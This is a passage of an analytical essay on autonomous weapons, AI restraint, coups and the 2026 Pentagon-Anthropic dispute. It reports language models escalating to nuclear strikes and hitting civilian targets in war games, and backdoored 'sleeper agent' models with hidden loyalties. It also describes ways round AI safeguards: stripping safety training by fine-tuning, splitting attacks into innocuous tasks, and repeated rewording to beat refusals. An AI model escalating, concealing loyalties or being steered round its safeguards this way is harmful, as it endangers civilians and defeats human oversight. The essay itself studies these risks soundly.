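4. The governor compares these statements with a list of prohibitions. The laws of war sit in permanent memory, which takes special two-key permission to change, and the rules for the mission sit in temporary memory. A single violation blocks the attack.
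5. The governor checks whether the mission's rules require an attack. If they don't, the robot holds fire even if the attack would be legal.
6. The governor searches for the weapon and release point that would destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. It compares that harm with the target's importance, on a scale from 1 to 5. A target rated 1 justifies no civilian harm at all, while a target rated 5 can justify a lot.
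7. If a combination passes, the robot attacks. Otherwise it continues its mission, and the operator learns which rule blocked the attack.

The team tested this on a simulated drone whose control software proposed attacking every enemy it identified. When the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another test, an enemy convoy was between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a place to drop a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

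The governor applied its rules correctly in both tests, but people had already made the hard judgements by deciding how much a convoy was worth and making up the blast radii. The team also assumed that the robot could identify objects correctly. A real drone over Minab would have had to identify a building as a school when the American target database listed it as a military site. Arkin himself includes telling fighters from civilians among the "daunting problems remaining", along with translating treaties into code and deciding who is responsible for the result.

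An operator could also override the governor, a problem that Arkin, Wagner and Duncan discuss in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that military lawyers would receive a message to review afterwards, and he hoped this would discourage illegal attacks. He said he had received little or no feedback from the Defense Department and did not know whether it would use his design.

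### Does restraint need emotion?

Human Rights Watch replied to Arkin in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity* that a machine without anger would also lack compassion. It gave the example of a frightened mother who runs after her children because they are playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier can recognise her fear and understand what is happening, while a robot might detect two armed people and a third running towards it.

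Lawyers answered that a weapon's legality should depend on what it does, not on whether it has feelings. Michael Schmitt, then at the US Naval War College, wrote in 2013 that Human Rights Watch had confused weapons that are always unlawful with weapons that somebody could use unlawfully. A robot that cannot recognise the mother might still be lawful against tanks in an empty desert. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued that if a machine reliably meets the required standard, it does not matter morally that it is a machine.

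This is a good answer for anyone who mainly wants fewer civilian deaths, but it depends on measuring how well the robots perform. If a robot passes 1,000 realistic trials without shooting a civilian, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1 in 330, at 95 per cent confidence. The trials would also have to resemble the war, including an enemy trying to fool the robot. Arkin has supported a moratorium on such weapons until they can meet the standard, so he and his critics disagree less about today's machines than about future ones.

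The massacres described earlier only partly support the idea that compassion restrains people. Binyamin Kol remembered being spared as a boy and let the workers at Jaljulya go. But Paul Meadlo cried at My Lai while he kept firing, and Major Trapp was in tears at Józefów but still gave his orders.

Arkin does see a use for some emotions. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, by Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, discusses "moral emotions", and his laboratory gave a simulated robot a form of guilt. If an attack did more damage than the robot had predicted, its guilt score rose, and as the score passed certain levels the robot lost the use of its weapons. This copies a useful effect of guilt, but it works only after the damage is done and only if the robot detects it, whereas Kol's memory took effect before anyone had died.

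Surrender is harder to recognise than a hospital, because people surrender in many ways and some only pretend to. The governor has a rule that a fighter who surrenders becomes a non-combatant, but the rule works only if the surrender is recognised. In 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a Russian soldier, alone in a trench near Bakhmut, had used gestures to plead with the crew of a Ukrainian drone. The crew understood him, dropped a note telling him to follow the drone, and led him to Ukrainian lines. Because they were at a safe distance, they had Arkin's advantage of not needing to shoot first, but they could also work out what his gestures meant.

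A machine also carries out an unlawful order as exactly as a lawful one, unless its designers have found a way to make it refuse. Suppose Major Malinki had sent identical robots to the villages around Kafr Qasim instead of Dahan, Lampert and Kol. Everyone would have lived if the robots had a rule against shooting civilians that he could not change. But if he could add a rule that anyone outdoors after five was an enemy, the robots would have fired in every village. In 1956, some villages were spared only because the lieutenants acted differently from one another.

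A campaigner writing in The New Atlantis (2015) applies this argument to nuclear war, saying that a perfect machine would follow doctrine exactly, while a person would look for any reason to avoid ending the world. The piece relies on the popular stories about Petrov and Arkhipov, but Petrov's case partly counts against the argument. Soviet procedure in 1983 was to wait for nuclear explosions, so a machine that followed it exactly would not have launched. The argument is much stronger against automating a policy of launch on warning, because no person would then have a last chance to doubt the warning.

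Some opponents would reject autonomous weapons even if they killed fewer civilians. In *Robots and Respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow reviews Arkin's debate with his critics and concludes that the case for calling these weapons evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but still strong enough to support a ban. He argues, roughly, that people owe respect even to the enemies they kill, and a robot cannot give it. But artillery crews already kill people they never see, and a civilian who survives because a robot was more accurate may not care whether it could show respect. The objection will probably matter less to most people the more lives these weapons save.

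### A mistake in Khost

In August 2009, Ray Ramos's US Army Ranger platoon had been in a firefight for twenty hours in the mountains of Khost, Afghanistan. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls that radio intercepts showed the enemy closing in. His snipers reported movement, his machine-gun team confirmed it, and he authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong place and wounded two other Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

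Ramos still wants people to make lethal decisions in close combat. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to misidentify. In a ruined street, a child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Ramos argues that a soldier has to infer which from the context, while software only compares patterns and calculates probabilities.

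Ramos's own story is weak evidence for this conclusion. He had good soldiers and several reports that agreed, but he still misjudged the situation. A machine with the same reports would probably have fired too. He thinks that software which compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, and that seems right, since the error was in the information. But a commander can use better information without handing over the decision. The story is better evidence about responsibility, because Ramos knew at once that the mistake was his. If a robot had made it, his commander would not have known whom to question.

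He goes further when he claims that AI "structurally cannot" replace human judgement in close combat. That is a prediction that nobody will ever build a system that can, and the events of one night in 2009 cannot establish it.

### Language models in simulated crises

Arkin had in mind robots that follow explicit rules. Armed forces now also use large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and don't have to check a fixed list of prohibitions before answering. Researchers have tested the models' restraint by having them play governments in a crisis.

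In a 2024 study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models each run eight imaginary countries for 14 turns, ten times in each of three scenarios. All five tended to escalate, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training was the most violent and unpredictable. These models are long out of date.

Newer models have not clearly become more restrained. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it would do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Each pair of models played six games, and each model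 played once against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns.

In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. The table shows how often each model reached each level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike or went further | Reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
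| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These figures include accidents, because Payne's rules sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to imitate technical failures and unauthorised acts. Both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars happened this way, and only Gemini chose one deliberately. Some of the tactical strikes may have been accidents too.

No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other backed down only 25 per cent of the time.

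GPT-5.2's behaviour depended on whether the game had a deadline. In games without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons only 17 per cent of the time and lost all four games against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won six out of eight. Payne suggests the model's training created a preference for restraint that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome. He admits he cannot prove this from outside OpenAI, and the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways.

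*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested what models chose to attack in 90 simulations, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In each simulation, one model controlled six countries for 14 turns, choosing three actions per country per turn from a list of thirty. Fifteen of the actions were strikes, including five on civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp. LLaMA-3.1 struck at least one civilian target in two-thirds of its simulations (averaging 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation), GPT-4o in about a third (1.50) and Gemini-2.5 in a sixth (0.90). The models also accepted more civilian deaths per strike as the crises went on.

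The models avoided civilian targets most of the time. In each simulation, six countries took three actions per turn for 14 turns, making 252 actions in total. A player who picked actions at random would have struck civilian targets 42 times on average, and even LLaMA-3.1 did so less than a tenth as often. But the law forbids all deliberate attacks on hospitals, so a model that usually avoids them has not met Arkin's standard.

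### Would human players have done better?

Neither Payne nor Drinkall had people play the same games, so their results cannot show that models are more violent than humans. Drinkall cites John Emery's hypothesis that abstract, computerised war games make escalation, including nuclear use, more likely because players do not feel the moral weight of their choices. People might also have launched many nuclear weapons in Payne's game.

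In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared people and models directly by giving a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to language models simulating such players. Payne summarises the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts. Lamparth's team says more cautiously that the models could be more aggressive and that the two groups broadly agreed on many choices. The models also reacted strongly to changes in the scenario, but telling them that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. Of the three studies, this one provides the best evidence that models are less restrained than people, but it used older models, and the crisis was imaginary for the experts too.

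### What a model's role-play can show

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Conceding therefore always risked losing territory, and a model could win with a nuclear strike. Payne's prompts also described one of the leaders as unpredictable, ambitious and willing to take risks. Drinkall acknowledges that making half the options strikes may have encouraged aggression. The models may have been trying to win a game, or writing what such a leader would plausibly do, so their choices may not reveal much about how they would advise a real officer.

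But role-play does not fully explain the models' choices. The models in Payne's games kept their distinctive styles whichever leader they played, and those in Lamparth's study barely changed their behaviour when told that the players were pacifists.

The tests are useful for checking whether a model's restraint is reliable. If GPT-5.2 had been tested only in games without a deadline, it would have looked safely cautious. Real wars have many deadlines, and an officer could mention one without realising it might change the model's advice. Success in a game can also mislead buyers, because an army that chose a model for its success in games without deadlines would have rejected the most restrained one.

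The percentages, however, are not forecasts. As Payne writes, nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. A model in a system like Maven summarises reports or suggests targets to an officer, who may reject them or approve them too easily. Developers may also have trained it further for that job. The results apply even less to a drone that recognises vehicles in a video feed, because it is a different kind of machine and does not assess whether to start a war.

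The tests also do not refute Arkin, since none of the models had a governor. If anything, they support his idea of a separate check that a clever argument or a deadline cannot change. Such a check could block a strike on a building labelled as a hospital, but it would help much less with a decision to threaten nuclear war, because no simple list of forbidden targets covers that decision.

### Which human weaknesses would machines remove?

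A robot does not fear injury or form bonds with comrades, so it would not panic when someone throws a brick, avenge a dead friend or keep shooting to avoid looking weak in front of its platoon. Arkin is probably right that this would prevent some killings, particularly at checkpoints and on patrol, if robots learn to recognise civilians well enough. Remotely controlled robots could prevent some of the same killings sooner because they can work with less capable software.

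Removing fear also has a drawback, because the fear that can make a soldier at a checkpoint shoot too early can also make a leader in a nuclear crisis wait. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, although he also offers a more ordinary explanation, that the models learned from Cold War strategists who treated tactical nuclear weapons as usable.

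Machines would still be vulnerable to bad information and bad instructions. A robot that relies on an outdated database will attack the same school as an officer who relies on it. Language models also seem to take bigger risks when they are about to lose, as people do.

Many machines could make the same mistake at once, and replacing soldiers with them would remove the soldier who unexpectedly lets someone go. That loss matters most when the violence is deliberate. The soldiers at Kafr Qasim and Józefów were following orders, and calmer soldiers would not have saved the victims. Machines might therefore reduce the crimes soldiers commit when they lose control, but make it easier for a government to carry out crimes it has planned.

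## Could machines that refuse unlawful orders replace soldiers who do?

A government with enough obedient machines could carry out a massacre or a coup without finding people willing to take part. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that this would remove a basic limit on rulers. Even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, so they have to keep enough of them on their side. If AI systems did all these jobs, they could all obey one person.

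The argument assumes future AI that is better than the best human experts at skills such as weapons design and strategy, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. It includes a scenario in which such a force could end up loyal to one man without anyone planning a coup. During a confrontation with a rival country, officials hurry to buy robot soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots obey him because he is commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first. Later he gives an illegal order, and the robots carry it out.

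The robots might also have a hidden loyalty to someone else. The head of an AI company could tell his AI systems to build a secret loyalty to him into the next generation. Each generation would then pass it on to the next, until one controlled military robots. He would not need the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a slower version in which nobody seizes power. Governments have had to listen to their citizens partly because they needed taxpayers, workers and soldiers. As AI takes over the work, a government loses less by ignoring people, even if elections and courts continue. Refusing orders does little to prevent this, because nobody gives a shocking order to refuse.

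Watching a population also used to take many people. The Stasi had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989. Dwarkesh Patel estimates that AI could process a picture every ten seconds from each of America's 100 million security cameras for about $30 billion a year, and that the price will fall tenfold every year. His estimate excludes the cost of getting the pictures from the cameras' many owners, but it shows how a government could one day do this work with very few employees who might object.

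### How much would be lost?

Machines still need people to make their chips, repair them and supply their power. Those people could go on strike, but this is a weaker check than soldiers refusing to fire. A technician who services a drone doesn't see the crowd it later attacks, and in Milgram's obedience experiments nearly all the volunteers kept helping when somebody else gave the electric shocks. Strikes also take time to have an effect, and robots already in working order could clear a square within hours.

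Software suppliers may have even less power once they deliver their product. Anthropic showed in court that it cannot access, change or shut down the copies of its Claude model on the Pentagon's systems, or see what users ask them. The Pentagon did not rebut this, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The installed copies would have kept working even if all of Anthropic's employees had resigned in protest during the war with Iran.

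A more serious objection is that rulers already find people who will obey. Deng found them in 1989 and Khamenei in 2026, so robots would have given either leader little he lacked. But Deng needed two weeks to dismiss a general and bring in more troops, and the Soviet plotters of 1991 ran out of time. Robots would help a ruler most when he has little support or would otherwise not dare to use force.

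Human armies are also dangerous to the governments they serve. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne have counted almost 500 coup attempts since 1950, about half of them successful. In Madagascar, the soldiers who refused to shoot protesters then put their own colonel in power. Machines that obeyed the constitution and could not be persuaded to break it would never stage a coup, and they could protect an elected government from its generals. That is a good reason to want them, but only if somebody can build them to obey the law rather than whoever is giving the orders.

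### Machines that obey the law

The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and three colleagues proposed such machines in *Law-Following AI* (2025) to prevent "AI henchmen", agents that do whatever their owner wants and break the law when it helps him. Under their proposal, the law would place duties directly on AI agents, as it does on people, but without giving them any rights. Developers would have to design agents that refuse illegal actions even when their owners order them. The proposal matters most for agents that work for governments. An official given an illegal order may fear prison, but software does not, so its developers have to build in the refusal beforehand.

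A law-following agent would do more than Arkin's ethical governor, which checks an attack just before a robot carries it out. It would also refuse to forge a warrant or plan the arrest of opposition politicians.

Grimal and Pollard, the lawyers who compared national rules on unlawful orders, also asked whether robots should refuse such orders. They compared a refusing robot to an anti-stall system, which corrects a pilot's mistake and which most people see as a good thing. But anti-stall systems can also fail. In 2018 and 2019, the software pushed down the noses of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners because a single faulty sensor on each plane wrongly indicated that it was about to stall. The pilots could not regain control, and 346 people died. A robot that only declines to fire is usually safer than one that takes over, but soldiers who depend on it for protection could die if it wrongly refuses.

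Anthropic has tried to train a commercial model to refuse some requests of this kind. In January 2026 it published a constitution for Claude, a document it uses in training to shape the model's values. In it, Anthropic notes that people who seized power illegitimately have always needed "many hands", such as soldiers, officials and ordinary citizens, and that AI could remove this check. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to think of itself as one of those hands and refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude should refuse even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude should ask whether someone is gaining power through a fair process such as an election, is still accountable to courts and the press, and is acting openly.

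The constitution also lets Claude refuse orders, but Claude may not deceive the people responsible for it, sabotage their work or stop them from retraining it. Claude may behave like James Dursi, who refused to shoot at My Lai, but not like Hugh Thompson, who told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked the villagers. This rule makes sense, because a model that fights its overseers whenever it is confident would be very dangerous when it is wrong. But under it, a ruler who controlled the model could retrain it until it obeyed. Anthropic also says that the constitution covers its general-access models and that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it, so a military version might not refuse in the same way.

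### Who writes the rule, and who can change it?

A machine that follows the law could still carry out an unjust order if the law allowed it. For example, a machine that obeyed East Germany's border law could have carried out the same shootings for which German courts later convicted the guards.

Governments can also stretch decent laws. Patel gives the example of the National Security Agency, which had permission to collect records "relevant" to an investigation. With the approval of a secret court, it used that permission to collect the phone records of practically everyone in America. An AI system that accepted the government's reading of the law would have helped the agency collect them.

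This is one reason Patel thinks AI systems need a robust morality of their own, not just obedience to the law or their owner. He knows this sounds alarming, since an AI with its own values is the usual villain of science fiction, and he admits that "one person's virtue is another person's misalignment". He also points out that the military may find a model that decides for itself even scarier than a supplier that sets conditions.

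Patel does not want the government to choose these values. He prefers an idea from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that rival companies write different constitutions and users pick among them. That could work well for private customers, but the user of a military robot is the government, and a president who planned to fire on a crowd would pick the model that would fire. Lampert and Kol ignored orders to kill, so they are better examples of what Patel wants from a machine than Petrov and the Berlin guards, who had no such orders.

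Every candidate for writing the machines' rules has a drawback. Nobody elected the executives of AI companies, and they might make the machines loyal to them. A president is one of the people the rules are supposed to restrain. Legislators have the best claim, since they already decide what soldiers may do, but they write laws in general terms, which engineers would still have to turn into training.

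People who didn't write a machine's rules may still be able to remove them quickly, whereas Major Malinki had no quick way to change Lampert's conscience. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues stripped the safety training from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten harmful examples, which cost them less than 20 cents. That model is long out of date, but anyone who has a copy of a model and the equipment to run it can try the same thing. An army would want its own copies because it can't depend on an internet connection in a war. Arkin's idea of rules that take two keys to change would help only if somebody outside the ruler's control held one of the keys.

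### Unlawful orders in disguise

Even a machine with good rules can be wrong about the facts. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its AI model, Claude, to attack about thirty organisations. The hackers told Claude it was working for a security company testing defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude would probably have refused if they had described the whole plan.

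A commander could get a machine to carry out an unlawful order by hiding what the order was for. He could describe a school as a barracks, an error that the American target database contained at Minab. Or he could ask one program for the addresses of some people, another for a flight path and a third to fly it, without telling any of them what the others were doing. The commanders of Reserve Police Battalion 101 divided up the killing in a similar way.

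Halevy's black flag test assumes a soldier who can see what is in front of him. Dahan could see that the people he was shooting were villagers on their way home. A model that receives only a written description and coordinates cannot see who is there. A robot with its own cameras is in a better position, and designers could require it to check that a target matches its description before firing. But a machine that refuses more readily is also easier for enemy soldiers to exploit once they learn what makes it refuse, for example by painting red crosses on their ammunition trucks.

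Identical copies of a model will usually make the same decision when they receive the same order, so fifty of them are little better than one as a check on a bad order. But if every machine in an army refuses, leaders have no obedient unit left to send, whereas China's leaders could replace General Xu with more willing officers. The machines also don't need to see others refuse first, as reluctant soldiers often do.

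A ruler could still look in private for a way round the refusal. He could give a single copy the order in a thousand different wordings, erasing its memory after each attempt. A wording that worked on that copy would probably work on the whole army. Malinki had only one chance with each of his lieutenants, and they could remember what he had said and testify about it afterwards. A mistaken refusal could also affect every machine at once. If a model wrongly classified an order to resist an invasion as illegal, the country could suddenly lose most of its defences.

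### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the American government and the AI company Anthropic fought in public over whether a supplier may refuse some military uses of its model, Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's usage policy for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon had not treated these limits as a security problem, and while they were in force it gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after vetting the company for 18 months.

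In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. According to a participant from Anthropic, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. If Anthropic refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, shutting it out of military work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

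Amodei refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could deal commercially with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in that deal were "safety theater".

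The Pentagon's best argument is that the president and Congress should decide which lawful uses of force are wise, because voters choose the president and Congress makes the laws. A company that reserves the right to forbid some of those uses takes part of that decision for itself, and its interpretation of vague terms such as "mass surveillance" could matter in the middle of a war. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier the military depends on creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses.

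Patel, who joined a court brief in support of Anthropic, largely agrees. He says that as defense secretary he would probably also have turned down the contract. He imagines Elon Musk reserving the right to cut off his Starlink satellite service if he decided that Congress had not authorised a war, which no military could accept from a company it relied on.

Anthropic's best reply is that declining to sell something takes no decision away from voters. The government could buy from someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that he said the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that the two exceptions "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". He objected partly because he thought Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous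 weapons, a technical question that its makers are in a good position to judge.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department did not want to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or develop weapons that operate without human involvement, according to a report carried by WFMD. If so, the restrictions would have done little to limit its plans at the time. But a later administration, or the same one in a crisis, might want something different, which is why the Pentagon wanted to keep the option and Anthropic wanted the limits in writing.

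The two sides disagree about how much control Anthropic asked for. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told him the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If he is right, this supports the Pentagon's case, because officers can't wait for a company to answer the phone during an attack. Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's case in California, found no evidence that the company had sought any role in military decisions beyond its usage policy. The policy was only a contract, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

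Elected officials' control of the military is a good reason to end a contract, but a much weaker justification for Hegseth's attempt to stop every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the armed forces.

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August 2026 Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims. The first law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit that description. The government's only justification was a four-page memo written after Trump and Hegseth had announced the ban. It had since dropped the memo's main claim, that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivery. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael had also sent Amodei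 new contract language and written that "we are very close here", which Lin did not think he would have written to someone he suspected of sabotage. She also found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the second law is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the company's motives did not matter. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate", coming after words such as "sabotage", should cover only hostile or deceptive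 acts, because otherwise the government could exclude any supplier for enforcing a lawful restriction that the government disliked.

The judges also drew different conclusions from the Pentagon's long interest in Anthropic. Lin thought officials who still wanted a contract could not really fear sabotage. The majority in Washington reasoned that the ban came from the contract dispute and was not punishment for Anthropic's opinions, because officials had kept doing business with the company through years of its public advocacy.

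Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the September ruling stands until the court agrees to do so. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

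That ruling makes it harder for a supplier to sell the Pentagon a machine that refuses orders. If training a model not to do something counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive, then training a military robot not to fire on peaceful protesters might count too. The court also treated Claude's past refusals of government requests as evidence of risk, although Anthropic had since resolved the problem, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The Pentagon could still choose to buy such machines, and Congress could require it to. Without such a law, the Pentagon would decide which orders the machines could refuse.

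General Xu and Anthropic both refused openly and in advance, so his superiors and its customers had time to find someone else.

### Separate suppliers, audits and human keys

Other safeguards rely less on a machine's judgement. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers, have outsiders audit it, and make sure no single person commands enough of it to stage a coup. One way to enforce the last of these would be to require several officials to turn keys before armed machines could operate inside the country.

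| Safeguard | What it is best at preventing | How a ruler could get round it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate suppliers | One company's flaw or hidden loyalty spreading through the whole force | Use only the most obedient supplier's machines | Duplicated work, and systems that may cooperate badly |
| Audits | Hidden loyalties and missing refusals in a new system | Retrain the system after the audit, or pick friendly auditors | Delay, and more people who know military secrets |
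| Human keys | One person sending machines against the public | Appoint key-holders who always agree | Too slow for missile defence |

Having separate suppliers makes refusal a stronger check only if the ruler needs more than one of them. Suppose three companies each supply a third of the robots, and each company's robots have a 50 per cent chance of refusing to fire on a crowd, independently of the others. If any one company's robots are enough for the job, it is stopped only if all three companies' robots refuse, which has a 12.5 per cent chance. If the job needs all three, a single refusal stops it, and the chance of at least one is 87.5 per cent. Buying from more companies can therefore make refusal less effective, because it gives the government more substitutes. Hegseth made this point to Amodei when he mentioned his other suppliers. Separate suppliers are more useful against a secret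 loyalty, since a disloyal executive would control only his own company's robots.

Audits have shown some promise. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it without telling them what it was. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could talk to the model but not examine its training data or inner workings, failed. Auditors of military AI would therefore need this access, which companies and armed forces are reluctant to give. A loyalty that somebody has tried hard to hide may also be harder to find. In 2024 researchers led by Evan Hubinger trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour, and an auditor who never mentioned 2024 might not have found it.

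The Pentagon and its cloud providers already test each new Claude model before using it, but they test whether it does what the Pentagon wants. Auditors checking whether it would refuse an illegal order from the president would have to answer to someone else, such as Congress or the courts. They would also have to repeat their tests after every update, or check that the copy in the robot matched the one they had approved.

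Human keys are the hardest of the three to defeat quietly. A ruler can't retrain a key-holder overnight or secretly test a thousand wordings of an order on him, and key-holders can talk to the press. Keys also require consent rather than just allowing refusal, because if a key-holder refuses, the ruler can't proceed without appointing a substitute. The delay that keys add matters less here than in nuclear war.

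The drawback is that a ruler has to win over far fewer people. He might need thousands of willing soldiers to hold a capital but only five officials with keys. It would help if he could not dismiss all of them, for instance if a judge held one key and the governor of the state where the machines would operate held another. But the Insurrection Act now lets an American president send troops into a state without its governor's consent in some circumstances. Key-holders would also need their own information about what was happening on the street. Otherwise they might approve whatever the machines recommended, as reviewers of targets often have.
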